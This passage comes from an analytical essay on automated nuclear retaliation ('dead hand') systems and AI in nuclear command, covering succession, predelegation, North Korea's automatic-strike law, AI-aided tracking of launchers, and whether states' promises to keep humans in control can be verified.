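A government might accept an unreliable machine if it had no other way to ensure retaliation after its leaders were killed, but most nuclear states have other ways. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that a state confident in its ability to strike back has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems than a state without that confidence. He offers this as a prediction, because there is hardly any evidence yet of how armed forces will use AI in these systems.

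### Submarines

A submarine on patrol keeps its missiles out of reach of a first strike. An attacker who destroyed every silo and government building would still have to expect retaliation from the submarine. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea at all times since 1969, and the United States, Russia and France also rely on missile submarines.

Submarines also give a state more time to order retaliation. A submarine is not about to be hit, so an order that reaches its captain two days after the attack is as useful as one that reaches him in six minutes. Lowther and McGiffin based their case for an American dead hand on the shortage of time, and submarines remove much of that shortage.

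Submarines do not replace the leaders who would order a launch. Any order also has to reach the boats by very-low-frequency radio, from a few transmitters that an attacker would try to destroy. American crews reportedly also need a combination, sent with the launch order, to open a safe containing a launch key. If its leaders were killed, the United States might therefore have hundreds of warheads at sea that nobody could launch. Britain accepted the opposite risk, that a few officers acting together could launch without permission, because its crews need no code from land.

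### Successors and flying command posts

A line of succession gives someone the legal right to decide. In the United States, authority passes from the president to the vice-president, the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the cabinet in a fixed order. One cabinet member stays away whenever the others gather for events such as the State of the Union address.

Adding people to the line of succession makes it harder to kill everyone on it, but also harder to establish quickly who is in charge. When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, the vice-president was on a plane from Texas, and the secretary of state told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although he was not next in line. FBI agents at the hospital took the president's clothes and nuclear code card as evidence. In a nuclear attack, similar confusion might leave officers hearing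 from two people who each sincerely believed they were president.

Flying command posts keep a few commanders alive and in touch with the forces. From February 1961 to July 1990, the US Air Force always had one in the air, code-named Looking Glass. A general on board could take over the bombers and missiles if they lost contact with their headquarters in Nebraska. The United States still has aircraft for this job but no longer keeps one airborne around the clock, so a surprise attack might destroy them on the ground. The general on board also needs authority to launch. The president can grant it beforehand, or the general can wait for the president's successor to call.

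### Authority given in advance

American presidents gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president. Declassified documents published by the National Security Archive show that Dwight Eisenhower approved this predelegation in May 1957 and that the commanders had detailed instructions by the end of 1959. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president, even if only because communications had failed. The arrangement stayed in force anyway, and Lyndon Johnson renewed it in 1964.

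The later documents describe standing orders that came close to automatic launch. Until October 1968, if the president had died in an attack or nobody could find him, American plans called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. This applied even if only one of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson then approved changes that allowed a limited response and called for a conventional response to a conventional attack.

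The earlier plan had several of the faults that critics find in a doomsday machine, though it involved no computer. The response was set in peacetime, the trigger was too broad, and the plan could have destroyed a country that had done nothing. The main difference was that officers would have had to carry it out, and some might have balked at bombing China in response to a Soviet attack.

Predelegation means authorizing officers in advance to launch nuclear weapons without a president's order. It solves the problem of a president's death more completely than succession does, because nobody has to find a successor. The United States keeps secret whether any officer has this authority today.

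### Britain's letters of last resort

Each new British prime minister handwrites a letter to the captains of the four missile submarines, and a copy goes into a safe on each boat. By the usual accounts, the prime minister can tell the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement or to put himself under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, the letters are destroyed unread.

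The captain may open the letter only after a series of checks has convinced him that the British state no longer exists. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A faulty receiver could in theory lead the captain to the wrong conclusion, but he can listen for days on several frequencies, while Perimeter's bunker crew might have had less than an hour.

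The letters do not guarantee retaliation, since a prime minister might have written "do nothing", and an enemy cannot know what is in them. But this uncertainty may not weaken deterrence much. Under the earlier illustrative calculation, any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent deters an attacker who stands to lose 99 times what he could gain.

These arrangements also back each other up. Suppose a state has four ways of getting a retaliation order through after its leaders die: a successor, an aircraft, a commander with advance authority, and a captain with a letter. If each has an even chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. Adding a machine with the same chance would raise this to about 97 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because an attack that knocked out most radio links would damage several of the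 four together. But the machine would also depend on such links.

### States with fewer options

A state with a small arsenal, no submarines regularly on patrol and one man in charge has few of these backups. Horowitz writes that North Korea and Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than other countries, because they may see their nuclear forces as highly vulnerable.

He adds a political reason that applies to autocrats. Many autocrats fear their own armies, so they promote officers for loyalty rather than skill and set up rival forces to watch each other. This makes a coup harder but the army less effective. Such a ruler may worry that soldiers who secretly oppose him would disobey an order to use nuclear weapons. Algorithms could reduce the number of people he needs to carry out the order.

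The AI Frontiers commentary predicts that authoritarian rulers would be the least willing to hand over a nuclear decision. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a ruler can have machines carry out his orders while keeping the decision for himself, as Soviet leaders could with their command rockets. Letting a machine give the order after his death would be a further step.

Small nuclear states keep many of their missiles on mobile launchers, and crews have to drive these out of shelters, raise the missiles and in some cases fuel them. A computer in a bunker cannot do any of this. It could fire missiles in silos, or missiles that crews had already raised and left connected to it, but those are much easier for an enemy to find and destroy. Even with an automatic launch system, a ruler who relies on mobile launchers would therefore need soldiers who still obeyed his orders after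 his death.

Horowitz notes that uncrewed submarines or bombers able to stay out for months could also make retaliation more reliable for a country with few launchers. He thinks most countries would probably avoid them if they expected to lose some control, though he calls Russia's interest in them "admittedly a large caveat". The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber. General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop". Like Poseidon, an uncrewed submarine would still need an order.

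### North Korea's "automatic" strike

North Korea is the only nuclear state known to have written automatic retaliation into law. Under the law it passed in September 2022, Kim Jong Un alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. But if the command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* quotes this wording and notes that the provision was new.

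The trigger is much broader than Perimeter's. The clause requires only an attack that endangers the command system, so a single conventional missile aimed at a headquarters could be enough, even without a nuclear explosion, a dead leader or a broken communications link. The same law allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first if it judges an attack on its nuclear command body to be imminent, according to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*.

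The targets of South Korea's Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation plan include the North's leadership. APLN, a network of former officials and experts in the Asia-Pacific, presumes in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that the clause in North Korea's nuclear law is meant to deter Seoul from carrying out the plan. A Reuters analysis from the week of the law, *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, carried by Lincoln Daily News, also linked the wording to fear of decapitation. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so a conventional strike is the likelier threat to Kim, which explains the clause's broad trigger.

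### A machine or standing orders?

In the clause, "automatically" could mean that officers, rather than a machine, must carry out a prepared plan without waiting for permission. A runner who starts too early may be automatically disqualified, for example, but an official still has to disqualify him.

APLN, by contrast, describes an "automated nuclear strike system" that would operate by a planned method once command and control had been neutralised. It says that assuming Kim had delegated his authority "might be an excessive interpretation". This reading fits Kim's insistence on controlling everything himself.

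But standing orders fit the rest of the evidence better. "Placed in danger" is a matter of judgement, and it is hard to see what sensor could measure it. Most of North Korea's missiles are on mobile launchers, which need crews. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, writes that the country's forces rehearse realistic nuclear strikes, and sees signs in these exercises that they are highly skilled at checking that orders are genuine. Officers who only had to watch a machine would not need to practise that. North Korea has not publicly shown an automatic launch system, but its secrecy makes this weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

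The next known change, in March 2026, made standing orders even more likely. North Korea's parliament revised the constitution, and Article 89 now gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim. The 2023 text only made him supreme commander of the armed forces in general, as a comparison in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* shows. The new article also lets him delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons to the Nuclear Forces Command, a body of people. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it "highly probable" that this does not change how North Korea actually controls its weapons. If so, some form of delegation existed before it was written into the constitution.

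The official text of North Korea's revised constitution appeared in November 2026 on Naenara, a state website that had not carried the constitution since March 2024. According to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026), the text confirmed the previously reported changes. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) also lists Kim's stronger authority over the nuclear forces among the main changes.

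Article 89 of the constitution says that Kim "may" delegate, but it doesn't order retaliation. Some newspapers reported in the spring that the constitution now required an automatic strike if Kim were killed. Financial Express' *What is North Korea’s new Constitution amendment on ‘automatic’ nuclear response*, which relays the Telegraph, is one example, but the passage it quotes comes from the nuclear policy law and is worded nearly the same as in 2022.

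The same reports link the revision to the removal of two other leaders that winter. American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. On 28 February, Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military officials. In *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Bulin calls the changes a likely response to these events. Andrei Lankov, a North Korea specialist at Kookmin University in Seoul, told the Telegraph that "Iran was the wake-up call". The killings may have influenced Article 89, which parliament passed within a month of Khamenei's death, but they cannot explain the automatic clause, which is more than three years older.

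Lankov also expects North Korean officers to obey an order to retaliate, because they would see any foreign attack as a threat to their own existence. If he is right, Kim has little need of a machine to replace them. But Article 89 leaves a gap, because Kim could die before delegating any authority, and the 2022 clause may be there to cover that case.

A standing order would not be automatic launch in the strict sense, but it could be just as dangerous if officers followed it exactly. In a conventional war, American or South Korean aircraft might bomb a communications centre without knowing that it also served the nuclear forces. A missile unit's commander would then have to decide whether the command system was "in danger", with orders to act immediately and perhaps no way to ask anyone. He would be in a similar position to the American commanders Bundy worried about in 1961.

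North Korea's position may also improve without automation. Han cites estimates that it had 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026 and was producing enough material for another 7 to 18 a year. Nine more years at that rate would bring the arsenal to roughly 120 to 260 if all the material went into weapons. An attacker would find it much harder to destroy them all, particularly if North Korea also managed to put some on submarines.

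### China, Pakistan and India

China has the strictest one-man command of the three. Horowitz thinks communist party states like China may be even more drawn than other autocracies to centralising control with AI, because they tend not to set up rival armed forces. But China's weapons have become steadily more secure. It has submarines, mobile missiles and several hundred new silos. Its no-first-use policy also assumes that it can absorb an attack. The AI Frontiers commentary puts China's stockpile at about 600 warheads, against 3,700 American ones, and notes that this much smaller force has deterred the United States.

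China is also building the satellites and radars it would need to launch on warning. A leader who expects to launch before the enemy's missiles arrive has less need for a system that retaliates automatically after his death, as long as he is alive to receive the warning. China has not said who would decide whether to launch if an attack killed its leader first.

Pakistan has more reason to worry. It is close to India, its territory is narrow, and it has no nuclear-powered submarines, although it has tested a cruise missile designed for launch from a submarine. The Nur Khan strike of 2025 showed how little time its leaders might have. Outside analysts generally believe that Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which makes theft and accidents less likely. Pakistan would have to give up this protection before any system could launch by itself. In a crisis, it could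 instead disperse the weapons and give local commanders more authority. That would bring the dangers of predelegation, but it would rely on existing officers and need no new technology.

In 2003 India announced a policy of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack, and said it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation "in all eventualities". It has since put nuclear missiles on a small fleet of submarines. A country with this policy needs forces and commanders that can survive a first attack, and India has spent its money on those. Nothing India has published suggests an interest in automatic launch.

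### How AI could help find hidden missiles

All of these judgements depend on submarines and mobile launchers staying hidden. AI could make them harder to hide by picking out launchers in satellite images, combining reports from many sensors and directing drones to follow a target.

The idea is older than today's AI. Geist and Lohn describe the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American project of the late 1980s that aimed to use expert systems to turn reconnaissance data into plans for crewed B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The computers of the time were not good enough to do this.

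An attacker that finds a mobile launcher may still miss it, because the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. RAND modelled this problem, including the limits of sensors and image processing, the weapon's speed and the area each explosion would cover. Geist and Lohn report that, with a flight time of ten minutes, destroying a single mobile launcher with high confidence would take three W88 warheads of 475 kilotons each, or five W76 warheads of 100 kilotons each. A kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tons of TNT. American submarines carry both types of warhead on Trident II missiles.

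One warhead is not enough because the target can move before the warhead arrives. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 6.7 kilometres in ten minutes, so if it could drive in any direction, it might be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. Halving the time to five minutes cuts the circle to about 35 square kilometres. The size of the circle depends on the time since the weapon last received the target's position, so an AI system that updated the aim during the flight would reduce the number of warheads needed. In RAND's analysis, one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by were enough. With flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough.

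By RAND's figures, an attacker would need 150 W88 warheads or 250 W76s to cover 50 launchers, even if he knew where each one was when he fired. He would also have to destroy all or nearly all of them. If he has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, and the results are independent, his chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it rises to about 82 per cent, which leaves almost a one in five chance that at least one launcher survives.

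### Is tracking getting easier?

Horowitz presents arguments on both sides. Drones could watch mobile launchers for long periods, and algorithms could combine data from several sources almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could give early warning of a passing submarine. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean project sought to build up ocean data and train AI to track submarines better than people can.

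But an attacker would have to track every launcher across a large country at once, send the positions to its weapons and strike before any launcher moved, all while the defender tried to hide them. Underwater drones are small, have little power and can barely communicate. Even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors to watch that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI. Horowitz calls the outcome unclear, but warns that the risk would grow if AI and these other technologies advanced faster than most experts assume.

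The 2026 war with Iran offers some evidence about hunting launchers on land. According to AI Frontiers, Iranian crews spent months trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones loitering overhead could find and destroy them. So AI-aided hunting can work against launchers when the attacker's aircraft can stay overhead. But a nuclear attacker would have to destroy nearly all the launchers on the first day, and some of Iran's were still firing months into the war. Russia and China are also far bigger than Iran and have better air defences. North Korea is smaller than Iran, but mountains and tunnels help hide its forces.

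A government might feel threatened long before tracking worked this well. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that continuous AI monitoring of nuclear forces, together with autonomous weapons loitering near them, could make states less confident that they could retaliate. States might then strike first in a crisis or build more weapons. Geist and Lohn suggest that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does, because the attacker may be tempted to try it and the defender cannot be sure the attacker won't.

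### What a state would do about it

A state whose weapons become easier to track has reason to fear losing them, but a dead hand would not solve that problem because it cannot fire missiles that an attack has already destroyed. The state would gain more from adding decoys, moving its launchers more often, sending more weapons to sea or building more weapons. It could also plan to fire before the attack landed. Horowitz expects fear of faster, AI-driven conventional war to push governments towards launch on warning and predelegation. Automation could save minutes in a launch on warning, but the machine would be relying on the kind of warning data that produced false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

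The case is different when rivals use AI to find leaders instead of launchers. Financial Express relays Iranian media reports that Israeli intelligence tracked Iran's leaders through hacked traffic cameras and other digital monitoring. Lankov's comments in the same article suggest that Pyongyang, which has few such cameras, worries more about satellites. A ruler who thinks an enemy can always find him has good reason to arrange for retaliation without him. But he can give several commanders in different places the authority to retaliate, and an enemy would then have to find all of them too.

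The RAND figures also point to a remedy that doesn't require any state to change its command system. A credible attack on mobile launchers needs weapons based very close to them, so Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance away. Other states can use satellites to count missiles and aircraft near a border, which is much easier than checking whether a computer can launch them.

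## Promises to keep humans in control, and whether they can be checked

Most nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. These promises differ in wording, few have any legal force, and nobody has found a reliable way to check them. If all nine states made the promise clearly and rivals could check that they kept it, much of the worry about doomsday machines would disappear.

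### What each state has promised

The table lists the main statements. Most of the wording comes from Kimball and from Su and colleagues, and India's comes from News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). States made several of the statements to conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

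| State | Wording | Date and form | Force and standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | July 2022, joint paper for an NPT conference | Political; no public withdrawal |
| United States | AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | 2024, act of Congress | Statement of policy in law; no reported repeal |
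| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | Report for the 2026 NPT conference | Political; current policy |
| United States, China | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 16 November 2024, accounts of the Biden–Xi meeting | Political; no public withdrawal |
| Russia | "Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | May 2026, report for the NPT conference | Political; current policy |
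| India | "The decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | 19 October 2026, statement at the UN | Political; current policy |
| Pakistan | Endorsed "maintaining human control and involvement" in nuclear decisions | September 2024, document from a Seoul summit on military AI | Political; no public withdrawal |
| North Korea, Israel | No comparable promise known | – | – |

The United States has kept its position through a change of government. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", and the Trump administration used almost the same words for the 2026 conference.

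The act of Congress is the only item in the table with the force of law, and it only states a policy. In 2023 members of Congress proposed a stronger measure that would have banned the use of government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not pass. Congress could have enforced that ban through its control of the budget, which is harder to do with a statement of policy.

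The United States also tried to spread the principle through its 2023 declaration on military AI, which it invited other governments to join. An early draft contained the 2022 sentence on human control, but Shanahan notes that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons had objected in private, fearing that a promise of human control would make a human decision to use the weapons look legitimate.

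Russia's written promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is firmer than its commander's explanation of it. In December 2024 General Karakayev, who runs the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because nobody had fully studied the AI his forces were introducing even for routine work. That objection would weaken as the technology matured. The government's report of May 2026 calls human involvement "an immutable constant".

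Su and colleagues found no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons from North Korea or Israel in 2025. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it would be awkward for it to make a promise about launching them. The automatic-strike clause in North Korea's 2022 law suggests that the country is not committed to keeping humans in control.

### The Biden–Xi understanding and what followed

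Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement at a meeting in Lima, and each government published it in its own account of the talks. They did not sign anything, define human control or set up a body to monitor compliance. The statement still mattered because China had stayed outside the other agreements. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) lists the United States, Britain and France as the only permanent members of the UN Security Council to sign the Seoul document.

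Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Kimball urged him and Donald Trump to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The two leaders instead agreed to a broader dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to both governments' texts, which are quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither text mentions nuclear weapons. Diplomats could raise nuclear command as one of the risks, but they don't have to. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

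Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Bessent's account is accurate, the new understanding covers far more decisions than the one reached in Lima, but it requires less, because someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

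### The United Nations vote and the Rome Declaration

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. It demands continued human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments have no legal duty to comply with the resolution.

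The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) gives 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, which appears to be the later count in the full Assembly. The United States, Russia, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it in committee (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), every nuclear weapon state either abstained or voted no.

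These votes look odd because the United States and France had already promised human control. Klare quotes an American explanation, but it concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the delegation saw as a step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control of the technology. The United States had voted for a similar text a year earlier. The United Nations record of the meeting does not list France among the five states that opposed the companion resolution or the five that abstained, so France presumably objected to something in the nuclear text. The problem may have been its scope, since Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Assembly wanted human control over whole command systems and asked governments to publish their doctrines.

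The Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026 goes further than the resolution, but no government backs it. More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and staff from leading AI companies, had met for three days at the Pope's summer residence. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, quotes their call for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command and launch systems, "so that meaningful human control is maintained". Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as reckless and meaningful, the points on which governments have avoided committing themselves. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke also quotes, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value depends on what governments do next.

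### Which arrangements would the words forbid?

The promises fall into two main groups. Biden and Xi's wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American, British and French wording also covers the steps that inform the decision and carry it out. The table shows how each wording applies to the five arrangements for retaliation.

| Arrangement | Human control over the decision | Human involvement in informing and executing it |
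|---|---|---|
| Riding out the attack | Allowed | Allowed |
| Launch under attack | Allowed | Allowed if people also assess the warning |
| Predelegation | Allowed | Allowed |
| Machine transfer of authority | Allowed, because officers decide | Doubtful if a machine alone finds that the leaders are gone |
| Automatic launch | Forbidden on the natural reading, but with a loophole | Forbidden on any ordinary reading |

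The loophole comes from decisions made in advance, such as the responses a president would choose in Lowther and McGiffin's system. A government could defend such a system under Biden and Xi's wording by saying that a human had made the decision earlier. This defence is much weaker under the 2022 wording, because no person would be involved in recognising the attack or sending the order. It also fits badly with the act of Congress, which calls for human action in carrying out the president's decision, although a lawyer might try to argue that switching on the automatic mode was such an action.

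The American promise covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as decisions to start it. Nobody can call off a doomsday machine once it has triggered, so a president who relied on one could not keep the part about ending nuclear use.

Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, would satisfy Biden and Xi's wording, because officers in a bunker make the last decision. It would also satisfy the 2022 wording, which requires people at each critical step, if those officers check for themselves that the country is under attack and the leadership is silent. The case that it complies is much weaker if they receive their authority from a machine and can see only its conclusion. Russia has accepted neither wording, and its own promise that human judgement plays "a decisive role" is vague enough to fit either arrangement.

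The automatic mode that Victor Khalin describes would be hard to reconcile with any of these promises. Moscow could still say that its leaders played the decisive role when they activated the system. Whether that counts as human control depends on how long before a launch the human decision can be made, and none of the promises in the table sets a time limit.

None of the wordings rules out standing orders to launch. A launch by North Korean officers under a prepared plan would be consistent with a promise of human control. So would a launch by the American commanders who, until 1968, had instructions to strike both the Soviet Union and China if the president died in an attack. A promise to keep machines out of the decision therefore does not ensure that humans will decide carefully.

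### How a person can approve a launch without deciding

Suppose a program reports nuclear explosions on home territory and puts the chance that the leaders are dead at 97 per cent. An officer in a bunker sees that figure, a recommendation to retaliate and a clock showing four minutes left. He has no other source of information, so he authorises the launch. His government has kept its promise that a human would make the decision, but he added nothing to the program's assessment.

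Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which summarises a meeting of 20 specialists, calls this nominal control. It lists what an officer would need for meaningful control: an understanding of the system, the ability to challenge its output, an independent assessment to compare that output with, and the authority and time to say no.

In the earlier illustrative example, officers who rejected half of a system's false triggers cut the false share from about 9 per cent to about 5. If they rejected only one in fifty, it would stay at about 9 per cent. Both systems have a human in the loop, so an outsider could not tell from the government's promise which one it had.

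The leader who makes the final decision may not know how much of the process leading up to it is automated. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council pointed out that the people briefing a leader might use AI to compile their information. It also records a worry that younger staff could trust AI too much and lack the skills to challenge it. Shanahan wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Kimball quotes the head of American nuclear forces telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission. He was describing the analysis of large data streams. That use is compatible with the American promise as long as people are also involved in informing the president.

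Governments have discussed a fuller definition of human control for non-nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 UN report that lists what an operator should be able to do: exercise judgement, limit the targets and duration of an attack, change the mission, and interrupt the system or switch it off. A dead hand that launched missiles by itself would not meet most of these requirements. But the big powers have not accepted such a list as binding. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement", and the Pentagon asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of conventional weapons.

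### Why compliance is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos. The Future of Life Institute's brief points out that they can't observe algorithms in the same way, and that governments keep both the algorithms and the command systems secret. Even checks on missiles and silos have become rarer, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

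Governments keep their retaliation systems secret partly out of habit, but also for a good reason. An inspector who learned which signals a system monitors would know how to fake them or hide an attack from it. An enemy with a list of the links between headquarters and the missiles would know which ones to cut. A state that opened its system to inspectors to prove it was harmless could make a decapitation strike easier, and states that already fear such a strike have the most to lose.

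An inspector would also have to show that no route to the missiles bypasses the control room where officers turn keys. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems. Checking every connection among them would require deep access to some of the most secret equipment any country has.

The owner could also change the system after the inspectors left. The wire that Podvig imagined in place of an officer would take minutes to install. If the upgraded Perimeter has both an automated and an automatic mode, as Khalin says, switching from the permitted version to the forbidden one may only take a change of setting. Inspectors who found officers in charge would therefore learn little about whether the leadership would keep them in charge during a war.

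Cryptography might solve part of the problem. A state could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its launch software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program but does not reveal the program's contents. A matching fingerprint on a later visit would be good evidence that the program had not changed, but it would not show what the program does or rule out a second computer elsewhere with its own link to the missiles. Experts at the Geneva roundtable recommended research on tools of this general kind, which let governments share some data without exposing the rest.

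The states have not agreed on what they would be checking. Su and colleagues note that in China the term for nuclear command, control and communications refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, making decisions and directing forces. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence about "command systems" and believe they had made different promises.

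### Partial remedies

Some proposals avoid foreign inspectors by having a government review its own command system for ways a fault, a hacker or human error could cause a launch. The United States carried out a fail-safe review of this kind in 2022, and Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover failures of AI models. Such reviews could prevent accidents even if no other country saw the results. They do little to reassure a rival, who has to take the government's word for what the reviewers found and whether anyone acted on it. Kimball recommends independent audits, but the auditors would need security clearances from the government they were auditing.

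The Future of Life Institute proposes that senior commanders from the five permanent members meet every two years, and that the five add a section on AI to the glossary of nuclear terms they have already prepared. A shared definition of human control would be useful, since most of the loopholes exist because there isn't one. However, experts at the Geneva roundtable found the five governments wary of the subject. The governments worried about confidentiality and competition, some thought the technology too immature to discuss, and some denied that there was any risk. The five had not even agreed on a joint statement that humans should remain responsible for nuclear decisions. Talks also tend to stop when relations are bad, which is when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

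Regular reporting would require less of governments. Kimball wants nuclear states to tell a standing group of experts which AI tools they use in nuclear command and how they limit the risks. A government could lie in such a report or fill it with generalities, as the single-sentence assurances of 2026 suggest. But outsiders could compare the claims in detailed reports with leaks, procurement records and the testimony of retired officers. Danwatch and its partners learned a great deal about Perimeter's bunker from purchasing documents, though not which mode its operators would use. The treaty conferences that now receive these reports also leave out India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT.

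Engineers could build limits into the equipment. Kimball proposes keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority, and the Pugwash summary suggests technical interlocks and restrictions on silent software updates. A lock that takes two people to operate is easier to demonstrate to a visitor than a limit written in software, but its owner can still remove it. Disconnecting the computer also doesn't help an officer who has four minutes to decide and only its screen to rely on, because he then connects its warning to the launch decision himself.

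Su and colleagues suggest a narrower target, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, by which they mainly mean uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. They think no such system is in operation yet, so governments would be giving up less. The ban might have to cover every uncrewed vehicle able to carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because otherwise a state could claim its vehicle was conventional. It would not cover a computer that launched ordinary nuclear missiles from silos.

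### Whether unverifiable promises are worth having

Sceptics have a strong legal case, because only the American act is binding. A government can drop the other promises as easily as Washington changed its vote on military AI between 2024 and 2025. Some experts cited by Su and colleagues say such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless governments add benchmarks and rules. Sceptics also suspect that leaders promise only what requires no sacrifice, which is how the AI Frontiers commentary explains the Biden–Xi understanding. If the commentary is right, that promise is sincere but has not changed what either government will do.

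Defenders do not claim that the promises are enforceable. Shanahan calls the 2024 understanding an important beginning and thinks automated launch authority is among the easier dangers to prohibit because everyone understands it. According to the Pugwash summary, problems with verification should not delay agreement on the basic rule that AI must never make the final decision. Mennesson and Harjani see the UN resolution mainly as a basis for further talks.

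The more practical defence of these promises is that they make an automatic system politically harder to adopt. A president who wanted one would have to explain to Congress and to allies why he was abandoning a promise that two administrations had made. Officers and contractors who objected could cite a public policy rather than their own opinion. The British and French governments would face similar arguments at home. A promise would restrain leaders much less in Russia and China, where few people can challenge them, and hardly at all in North Korea.

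A promise to keep humans in control also makes it harder for a government to use the machine as a deterrent. A secret machine deters nobody, so the government would have to announce or hint that the promise no longer held. But a leader who wants retaliation for its own sake, or who trusts a machine more than his officers, could build one secretly and keep repeating the promise. In a severe crisis, a government that expected to be destroyed within hours might also abandon the promise openly, since it would hardly worry about its reputation.

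There is little evidence on how much promises of human control restrain governments. No government is publicly known to have abandoned a nuclear project because of such a promise, but the oldest statement in the table dates only from 2022.
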